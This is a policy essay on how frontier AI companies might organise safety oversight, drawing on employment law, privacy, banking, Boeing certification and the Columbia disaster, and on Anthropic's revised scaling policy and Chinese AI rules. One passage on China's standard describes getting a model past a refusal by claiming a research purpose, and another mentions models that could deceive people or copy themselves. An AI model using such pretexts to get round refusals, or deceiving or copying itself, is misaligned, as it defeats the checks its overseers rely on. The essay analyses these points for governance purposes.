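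Neither company's documents show which of these happens. Finding out would require inside knowledge of who attended the meeting where executives approved a model, what they had read, and whether anyone there could have delayed the model because of a legal tier. The AI Office could investigate this for a single release by asking when the company wrote its justification for accepting the risks. The justification was probably part of the decision if executives read it before they decided, but not if a lawyer wrote it the following week.

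## Evidence from banking, aviation, spaceflight and data protection

Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for policies, offices and documents that signal obedience to a law without changing what the organisation does. A justification that a lawyer writes after the decision is one example. Frontier developers have not had legal duties long enough to show how common symbolic compliance will be among them. Older industries have decades of experience with the problem and with two possible remedies, putting specialists inside operations and giving independent staff the power to refuse.

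### Symbolic compliance in employment law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to prevent it. Many created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. An employer can adopt all of these and still promote the same kinds of people as before. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of her book *Working Law*, Edelman argues that such practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it, and leave managers free to act as they like.

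Courts then made the problem worse. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe "legal endogeneity", in which the organisations a law regulates help decide what it means. Employers first come to see grievance procedures and similar structures as signs of a well-run, law-abiding company. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers cite these structures in its defence. Judges who have seen the same structures at many respectable companies begin to treat them as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. Other employers then have a legal reason to copy the structures, whether or not they work.

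*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) measured the effect in a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Act. It identified cases in which a judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, without examining how it worked. Employers were much more likely to win these cases. Part of the association may arise because judges who already favour the employer mention its grievance procedure to strengthen their opinions. The reasoning is poor either way, because a procedure can exist for years without anyone using it fairly.

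AI regulators could easily make the same mistake as Edelman's judges by checking only that a company has the committee, executives and auditors described in the European Code of Practice.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might become effective. A hotline set up for show can still help a determined employee, and a safety framework meant as publicity can embarrass executives when a model crosses one of its thresholds.

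### Privacy officers and engineers

Two legal scholars, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, looked for companies in which privacy law had changed everyday work. In *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, they describe almost 100 interviews with leading corporate privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals. The interviews covered the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’* (2016) from the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals.

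Companies in Germany and the United States had the strongest privacy practices, and their privacy officers had the most power and the most influence on company strategy, according to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024 edition). France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there tended to develop compliance processes instead of making privacy part of other work.

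Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Solove in an interview that a company cannot leave privacy to one person or one compliance unit. They found that privacy protection worked best when a company placed privacy specialists inside its business units, where they could influence a product throughout its development. An AI company that followed this advice would have a senior safety officer with a say in strategy and safety specialists working beside the people who train models.

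The interviews are good evidence of how leading privacy officers organise their work, but weaker evidence that customers' data is safer. The officers described their own offices, and the researchers chose people with a reputation for doing the job well. Five countries are also too few to show why Germany and the United States did better, because those two differ from France and Spain in much more than the wording of their privacy laws.

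Legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed and observed the engineers whose products chief privacy officers were supposed to influence. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2017) reports the first findings of this ethnographic study. The strong commitment to privacy that Bamberger and Mulligan had found among chief privacy officers was not spreading through technology companies. Waldman attributes this partly to the law and to theories of privacy, and partly to how companies organise themselves and how engineers think about their work.

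Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. By then, technology companies had hired thousands of privacy professionals and lawyers, who Waldman says wrote policies, interpreted the law, translated legal requirements into technical specifications and set up internal systems. All of this work could be part of built-in governance, so we can't tell from a list of their duties whether they changed a product. Fieldwork like this can show how privacy gets lost between a privacy officer and an engineer, but not how often, because it covers only the people and companies that agree to take part.

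Both accounts could be accurate, because a privacy officer can have the chief executive's full attention and still be unknown to the engineer who decides what data an app collects. Waldman's findings are a reason to put specialists closer to the engineers. They are also a reason to doubt a company's claim to have done so if it comes only from the head of the privacy office. Most public accounts of safety procedures at AI companies come from the companies' own policies. An engineer who starts training runs could give better evidence by describing the last time a safety specialist made her change one.

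### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks provide the best statistical evidence on independent risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They read each company's annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and built an index of the strength and independence of its risk management from six measures:

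- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

The pay measures are a rough proxy for power, on the theory that a bank pays more to people with more influence. When a risk officer was not among the five highest-paid executives, the bank did not have to publish the officer's salary, so Ellul and Yerramilli estimated it as just below the fifth-highest executive's.

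Banks with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better shareholder returns and less tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Tail risk here means the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of days. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on their worst days, so a reduction of that size would have been modest, cutting the loss to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

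Stronger risk officers may have restrained traders who were taking excessive risks. But a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have survived just as well without the officer. Conversely, banks that plan to take large risks may hire the strongest risk managers, which would make risk management look less useful than it is.

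Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for the explanation based on caution. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than the others did. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both their lending and their choice of risk officer.

The researchers tried to rule this out in two ways. First, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. The association remained, but a new chief executive could still have promoted the risk officer and cut back on risky loans in the same year. Second, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own appetite for risk should not affect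 its competitors' reforms, so it should not influence the predicted score. The association still remained. This test assumes that the competitors' reforms had no other connection with the bank's later losses, which is hard to verify because banks of similar size often face similar markets and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that both explanations probably matter and are very difficult to separate.

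An earlier version of the study reported that banks with strong risk management had held fewer mortgage-backed securities, the investments at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 version, this result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

A company also can't tell from the index which of its components to copy. The risk officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits in the crisis, while an active and experienced risk committee was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a significant association with tail risk on its own. Having a risk officer was clearly not enough, since only 40% of the banks had one in 1994 but all of them did by 2008, including those about to lose enormous sums. An AI company that creates the post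 but gives its holder little power should not expect much benefit from it.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

A bank's risk officer works separately from the traders. American aviation combines independence with inside knowledge by asking some of a manufacturer's employees to act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may authorise a company to approve parts of its own aircraft, and Boeing has held this authorisation since 2009. More than 1,000 people in a special unit at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work the law treats them as distinct from the company and requires them to act independently of it.

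After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review. The panel's final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA.

Boeing had reorganised the unit in 2021 to separate its management from the design engineers and the business. The panel found that this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still punish a member through pay or the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Some members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for. The supervisor who controlled an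 engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of how well that engineer had done the regulator's work.

Part of Boeing's reorganisation had not taken effect in practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the company's reforms had worked, Boeing provided none. In 2022, product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses.

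Independence also made some members of the unit hesitant to discuss compliance with designers, and some said that colleagues saw a heated discussion as interference. If designers and certifiers avoid each other, a designer may learn about a problem only after finishing the design, the usual complaint about compliance departments. The panel recommended that Boeing make clear to both groups that unit members could advise designers without either side putting improper pressure on the other.

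The FAA did not always support the people acting for it. FAA employees described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. Experienced people were also leaving both organisations. The government evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies could be overruled in the same way if their superiors in Washington settled disputes directly with the chief executive.

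The panel did not investigate the crashes or compare Boeing with a manufacturer that had no such authorisation, so its findings do not show that delegated certification makes aircraft less safe. The interviews may understate the pressure, because some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both.

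### The warnings about Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke apart when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch and worried about it for much of the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why their concerns did not change the outcome.

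The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to learn more about the damage. On the seventh day of the flight, a manager telephoned the Department of Defense, whose representative began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the search stopped. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers assessing the damage, drafted an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

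The engineers believed they had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but without pictures they could not show how bad the damage was. The board saw this as reversing the usual burden of proof, since an organisation doing something dangerous should have to prove that it is safe. OpenAI's August 2026 rule for alarms during training places the burden of proof correctly.

The warning also weakened as it passed up to management. The engineers had estimated the damage with a mathematical tool called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the standard debris in the tool's database. They explained this and other uncertainties at a crowded briefing. An hour later, a manager summarised their work to Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question, and Ham understood that the shuttle might need some repairs after landing.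 The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight, so Ham's team did not override a clear warning. This makes Columbia a better comparison for AI companies, where an evaluator will often have a worrying result but no proof that the model is dangerous. A good escalation path has to give the decision-maker both the conclusion and the uncertainty behind it.

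NASA had safety staff at all the important meetings, but the board found them "present but passive". They depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. A safety chief at the Johnson Space Center was also supposed to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that year, but safety staff still could not stop a launch, because the office's head had no direct authority and safety staff elsewhere got most of their money from the activities they were checking. Government auditors objected to the funding in 1990, but NASA still had not changed it when Columbia was lost.

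The board therefore called for an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. Under the recommendation, as published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The power to classify anomalies would have mattered in January 2003, because managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

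An authority of this kind would be much more involved in the engineering than an auditor. The board's main model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The people responsible for its technical requirements are also responsible for safety, and they do not answer to the managers in charge of costs and schedules. They know enough to do their own analysis, which NASA's safety staff could not do.

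The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed on 2.9% of launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each one, which could help explain the difference. The board picked both organisations because they were successful, so they are weak evidence of how often the same arrangement fails elsewhere. An investigation that starts from a disaster has a similar limitation, because it does not count the times managers dismissed an engineer's worry and were right.

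### How far the lessons apply to AI companies

The evidence supports both kinds of reform, though few of the studies test them directly against each other.

| Evidence | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with privacy officers | Specialists inside business units, led by a senior officer | The officers described their own work |
| Waldman's fieldwork among engineers | Specialists inside operations, since a senior officer's views may never reach the engineers | It cannot show how common the problem is |
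| Court rulings on employment discrimination | Independent checks on whether a procedure works | Judges may cite a procedure to support a decision they have already made |
| Risk management at banks | A powerful risk officer and an active board committee | Cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and safer loans |
| Certification at Boeing | Both: staff with inside knowledge, whose pay and careers their managers do not control | The panel had no comparison company |
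| The loss of Columbia | Both: engineers close to the work, with separate funding and the power to refuse | It is one accident, studied afterwards |

The Boeing and Columbia cases seem the most useful for AI companies because they show what can go wrong when an organization tries to have specialists work closely with engineers and stay independent of them. A specialist can sit beside the engineers and still be independent if someone else sets her salary, pays for her analysis and supports her when she refuses. Moving her desk or changing the supervisor listed for her on an organization chart does very little to protect that independence.

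AI companies would find some of these arrangements harder to copy. An aircraft certifier can check a wing against a published load standard, but there is no equally settled measure of how dangerous an AI model is. An independent technical authority at OpenAI would therefore have to invent many of the standards it enforced, and executives could more easily dismiss its objections as a difference of opinion. This weakens the authority's position but makes its independence more valuable, because people who want to release a model can more easily interpret an unclear result in their own favour.

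Experienced inspectors are also scarce. The FAA and Boeing had trouble keeping enough qualified people, even though aviation has a long history of certification. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model, and the AI companies employ many of them. A regulator that authorised some of those employees to act on its behalf would gain their expertise but have few staff of its own who could spot their mistakes.

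The banking results may transfer least well. The study measured losses to the banks' shareholders, who have reason to want a strong risk officer. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, much of the harm falls on people with no connection to the company, so its owners have less reason to give a risk officer power. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the study on them. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 banks in a financial crisis that hit them all at once, and still could not be sure why some did better than others.

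## Arguments for and against treating regulation as a design input

People who want legal duties to shape a company's roles and systems from the start can mean two quite different things.

In the weak form, a company lists its legal duties before it designs anything, so that its designs do not make those duties hard to meet. Tarn's engineers would learn that Tarn must report some incidents to a regulator within 24 hours, and build logs that staff can search at night. Tarn would still decide for itself who may stop a model and why.

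In the strong form, legal duties determine who decides and on what evidence. Tarn would give the power to hold a release to whichever officer the law describes, and that officer would hold a model if it met the legal definition of dangerous. Suppose evaluators found that a model could help someone poison 30 people. That harm falls short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so an officer who relied only on this definition would not hold the model. Under the weak form, the safety lead could still hold it.

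The case for either form rests on four premises: that a company can meet some duties only if the necessary records and authority already exist, that safeguards cost more and are easier to waive when a company adds them late, that the law restrains rivals too, and that the law is clear and stable enough to design for.

### Duties that depend on existing records

A company can write an incident report within New York's 72-hour deadline, but it cannot include information from logs it never kept.

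China's rules on training data are an even clearer example. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains a draft national standard from May 2024. The draft requires developers to keep licences for open-source data, authorisation records for users' data, contracts for data they buy and collection records for data they gather themselves. A developer that spent a year gathering data without noting the sources could not produce accurate records afterwards. It might falsify them, since an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it.

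The usual objection is that engineers can work closely with a compliance team without merging with it. Tarn's engineers could keep the logs and page a compliance officer after every serious alert, and the officer could file the report. Tarn would not have to change who approves releases. A separate team may even handle the reporting better, because the engineers will be busy containing the model.

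But engineers can only pass on what they have recorded, and someone has to tell them what to record before a training run starts. This reply is strong on records but weaker on authority, because the short deadlines are for telling officials about an incident, and Tarn could meet them all without anyone having the power to stop a model. Authority matters more under the European Code of Practice, which may require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that has not decided who can do this will lose time deciding during an emergency. Even so, Tarn could choose that person in advance and keep its compliance department separate.

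### The cost of adding safeguards late

Olga Mack, who runs a company that certifies contracts, argued on the legal news site Above the Law that many AI rules affect a product's core structure, so a company that ignores them until the end faces expensive redesigns. This is plausible for frontier models. If evaluators find in the week before launch that a model needs different training, the company may have to repeat months of work. Executives will also be more tempted to waive a safeguard so close to launch.

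Mack gives no figures, however, and no frontier developer appears to have published a comparison of adding the same safeguard early and late. The best inside account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision of the policy that February and writes in a personal capacity.

The original policy required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, once they might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without something very much like the policy. Researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the requirement. Engineers then had to add the filters to Anthropic's products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, judged requests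 for exemptions, and worked to make sure that outside companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

This is decent evidence that a requirement set in advance can get many busy teams to cooperate. But Anthropic imposed this requirement on itself, so the account does not show that a legal duty would work as well. Karnofsky also helped to invent this kind of policy, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

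The policy worked less well for security. It led staff to focus on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's network, which make a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

The safeguards for more capable future models caused the most trouble. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could either pursue solutions that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement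 would not apply soon. Anthropic rewrote the policy before the requirement applied. So a company can also waive a safeguard it promised early if the promise proves too hard to keep.

### What Chinese companies built into their launches

China offers a possible test, because developers there need official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, argues in the trade publication Compliance Week that Chinese companies launched faster because they prepared their filings while they built their products. In the process Hogue-Spears describes, compliance staff specify at the start what evidence the regulator needs, and engineers document the model's purpose, data, safety controls and test results as they work. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the new rules took effect. The number of services in the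 official filing category grew from 64 in 2023 to 346 by April 2025.

Other sources confirm part of this account. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Before launch, a company gives the internet regulator accounts to test the model, and it may have to retrain the model several times before officials are satisfied. It must also submit its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. An Alibaba white paper from February 2024 describes a similar process, from filtering training data to monitoring the finished product. Chinese developers therefore have to work on their filings well before launch.

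This evidence does not show that preparing early made the companies faster. Hogue-Spears gives no account from inside a company and does not compare companies that prepared early with those that did not. Baidu's 16 days are weak evidence because the company may have been dealing with officials long before the rules took effect. The number of approved services would have grown anyway as more companies built chatbots, and the government does not publish failed applications. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of China's 305 models had registered, though some of the others came from research institutions that may never have applied.

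At least one company could not have designed its model for the official tests, because it did not know what they measured. Euronews (2024) reports that the company told the Financial Times its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting".

The Chinese rules also deal mostly with censorship. The 2024 draft lists 31 risks and has the strictest tests for political content. An earlier technical document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the draft omits this. It is much easier to require a chatbot to refuse 95% of a set of forbidden questions than to specify when a model has become too dangerous to train.

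The final version of the standard has become the practical benchmark for registering large models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). But in a note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The Chinese example therefore supports the idea that legal duties can affect how engineers build a model, but it is not good evidence that early compliance saves time or makes models safer.

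### A law that binds rivals

A company loses less by delaying a model if its competitors have to delay theirs too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety lead at a company called Tarn wants to delay a release for a month. If Tarn waits alone, it will lose $200 million in contracts to a rival with a similar model. If the law makes the rival wait too, most customers will wait, and Tarn will lose only $30 million. The chief executive thinks avoiding the safety risk is worth $100 million to the company, so she will overrule the safety lead in the first case and support the delay in the second. A law could therefore protect an internal decision without giving the safety lead any new power.

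Anthropic used similar reasoning when it removed its implied promise to pause. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The company writes that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

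The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could do the work of top research teams, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. It thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

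Common rules could also make some safeguards cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer has to protect its most capable models against the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. However, Anthropic also cites a RAND report's conclusion that no one can yet achieve the highest of its security levels, which is designed to stop the most capable state attackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies.

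Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real. They consider three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the policy's escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. This would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, although they were initially rather negative about the change and still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness.

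They also argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should campaign harder for it. They say a pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release. Anthropic can reply that it has planned to publish proposals for rules that become stricter as risks increase. But critics thought the draft bill it later circulated in Washington was too weak. Anthropic's case for abandoning a promise because its rivals are unregulated would be more persuasive if it had pressed for strong rules.

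Karnofsky is more sceptical about pausing than Anthropic's published argument might suggest. He does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he expects a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone during this period might seem to be raising a false alarm. If he is right, a law might have to require every developer to stop on uncertain evidence, and legislators may be reluctant to pass it.

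A law would at least make it harder for a company to back out of a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A defender of the original policies replied that those policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

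Existing American laws do little to help Tarn's safety lead in this way. They mostly hold each company to its own framework, so a rival that promised less could legally release its model while Tarn waited. Such laws can also give a company a reason to promise less, since it can be fined for breaking a promise.

A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that California counts as large, so the fine alone may not change what companies promise. Bad publicity may matter more. A company can also limit what it promises without a law, as Anthropic does in its current policy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals on which the company grades itself, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic has given other reasons for this choice, mainly that ambitious but achievable goals motivate staff.

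The best reply is for legislators to set the minimum themselves. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise to get the Board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. If a law required this of every large developer, no company could gain an advantage by leaving it out of its framework. A company would then have a reason to design the approval into its releases, and its rivals would face the same delay.

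### Whether the law is clear and stable enough

Engineers cannot build to a specification that keeps changing. California, New York and the European Union already define reportable incidents differently, and several bills under discussion in Congress could add new duties.

Rules can also fall behind the technology. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

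Even counting the operations is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing power developers use to generate training data with other models, to run failed experiments, and to continue training models after release. States could decide differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the limit. If Tarn's release software checked only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would skip a smaller model that had learned to break into computer networks.

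A threshold based on what a model can do would measure the danger more directly but be harder to apply. Anthropic found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were also available. Putting the same threshold in a statute would not make the evidence clearer.

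Chinese lawyers complained to Bit Wise that the approval process kept changing, so one company's experience could differ from another's, or from what had happened three months earlier. A company that designed its launch around the current procedure might have had to redesign the launch before the product was ready.

A defender of the weak form can reply that a company should design for the parts of the law that are likely to last. California, New York and the European Code all require a company to report serious incidents and explain how it manages its risks. Tarn could build one incident log and one record of release decisions, and keep the deadlines and definitions in a separate list that its lawyers update. If New York shortened a deadline, Tarn would change one number in that list. This reply does little for the strong form, because a company that bases its decisions to hold a model on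 the law depends on the definitions most likely to change.

### The legal minimum as a target

Someone could accept all four premises and still think it unwise to design a company around the law. One worry is that staff will do only what the law requires. Karnofsky fears a similar effect from voluntary policies. People who have to carry out a safeguard they think is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. He calls this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target.

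China's 2024 draft standard requires developers to test whether their models refuse forbidden questions, but it does not require testers to try to trick the models. A model could therefore refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer it if a user claimed to be researching foreign misinformation. Chinese companies have other controls that would probably catch this simple trick. But a company that stopped at the required test would not know how its model responded to people trying to get around its refusals.

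Officials can keep the minimum from becoming the target if they look beyond the written test. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommends exceeding the draft standard because provincial regulators often demand more than it requires. The draft requires a bank of 2,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse, while NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a rate of at least 97%. American and European regulators could similarly ask how a safeguard performs against a determined attacker, but they would need enough skilled staff to judge the answer. If regulators lack such staff, companies might settle for symbolic compliance, as companies in older industries have.

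### Fear of putting warnings in writing

An evaluator who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon should say so plainly in her report. If she expects a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer to read it, she may instead write that the results "merit further review", or phone someone and leave no record. The directors will then receive a weaker warning than she meant to give. Designing records mainly for regulators would make this worse, because staff would write every document with an outside reader in mind.

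A law can also discourage a company from looking for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a company becomes subject to regulation only when its model has dangerous properties, it has a reason not to investigate them or disclose what it finds. Anthropic acknowledged a similar incentive under its old policy, although it had chosen those burdens itself. Karnofsky also felt that the policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

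People outside the companies do not know how often legal fears change what AI staff write, and it would be hard to find out, because a warning left out of a document leaves little trace. Legislators can still reduce the incentive to stay silent. They can punish a company more severely for hiding a danger than for finding one, and keep reports to regulators confidential, as California does with summaries of internal risks. They can also reward companies that look for problems. Hogue-Spears notes that under Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination, a company may have a defence if it finds and corrects a violation and follows a recognised framework for managing risks.

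Companies can make written objections a normal part of a release. Anthropic's policy requires the company to send internal comments on a Risk Report to the Board, so an employee who writes a blunt comment is following procedure. This doesn't protect a company from every lawsuit, but leaving a serious warning unwritten is poor protection, since the company may later have to explain why it released a dangerous model and kept no record of having considered the danger.

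### Lawyers and safety judgements

Under the strong form, a disagreement about danger can become a disagreement about a legal definition, which lawyers are best placed to settle. In the hypothetical Heron case, two biologists think the model's safeguards have serious gaps. A lawyer asks whether they can show a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will harm more than 50 people. They cannot quantify the risk, so the lawyer concludes that the legal threshold has not been met, and executives treat this as permission to release Heron. The lawyer has answered the legal question correctly, but nobody has addressed the biologists' concern about the safeguards.

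Lawyers can also make a cautious scientist harder to ignore. A chief executive might dismiss a biologist's estimate as just one opinion, but would probably hesitate if the general counsel warned that the release would break the law. Mack wants lawyers to learn enough about the technology to turn legal duties into goals for engineers. This seems useful for incident logs and deadlines, where the goals can be quite exact.

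A company can get these benefits without handing safety decisions to its lawyers. It could let them delay a release, such as Heron's, if it might be illegal, but not approve one that the safety lead wants to hold. This rule is compatible with the weak form. A supporter of the strong form would have to explain why the safety lead should keep a power that goes beyond the legal definition, and the most natural explanation is that the definition misses some dangers.

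### Large companies and the rules they design for

Frontier developers can influence the laws they will have to follow. Karnofsky writes that one of the original goals of policies like Anthropic's was to test practices that governments could later adopt. Regulators in California, New York and the European Union have adopted some of these practices. A company whose procedures became law can easily design for regulation, because it has already built most of what the law requires. The law is then a less independent check on the company than it appears.

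Companies can also try to weaken rules they dislike. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required developers to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve these qualities, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, which treats the change as part of a long dispute over such rules. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly argued for fewer controls on training data and more on model outputs. Neither example proves that lobbying caused a change. The first draft may have been impossible to obey, since no developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are accurate.

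One good reason to let companies influence the rules is that they know which safeguards work. A regulator that had never seen a jailbreak filter in use might require one that blocks ordinary chemistry homework. But large companies may prefer rules that they can easily afford and smaller competitors cannot. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. In China, a few established companies lead the register of algorithms, but many smaller ones appear in it too, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*. So the filing rules have not shut small companies out, though the register does not record how many gave up before filing.

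### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would answer several of these objections by having the law cover the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. The set of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models they build, so legislators would have to revise this test less often than a threshold based on computing operations.

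One argument for regulating frontier AI developers, rather than only their individual models, rests on a comparison with medicine and banking. Regulators can reasonably approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's safe financial product, however, can become risky overnight if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank. A frontier model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's monitoring, security and staff. Models can also be riskier together than apart. For example, a developer might have a skilled autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but someone could combine them, and rules that assess each model separately could miss that risk.

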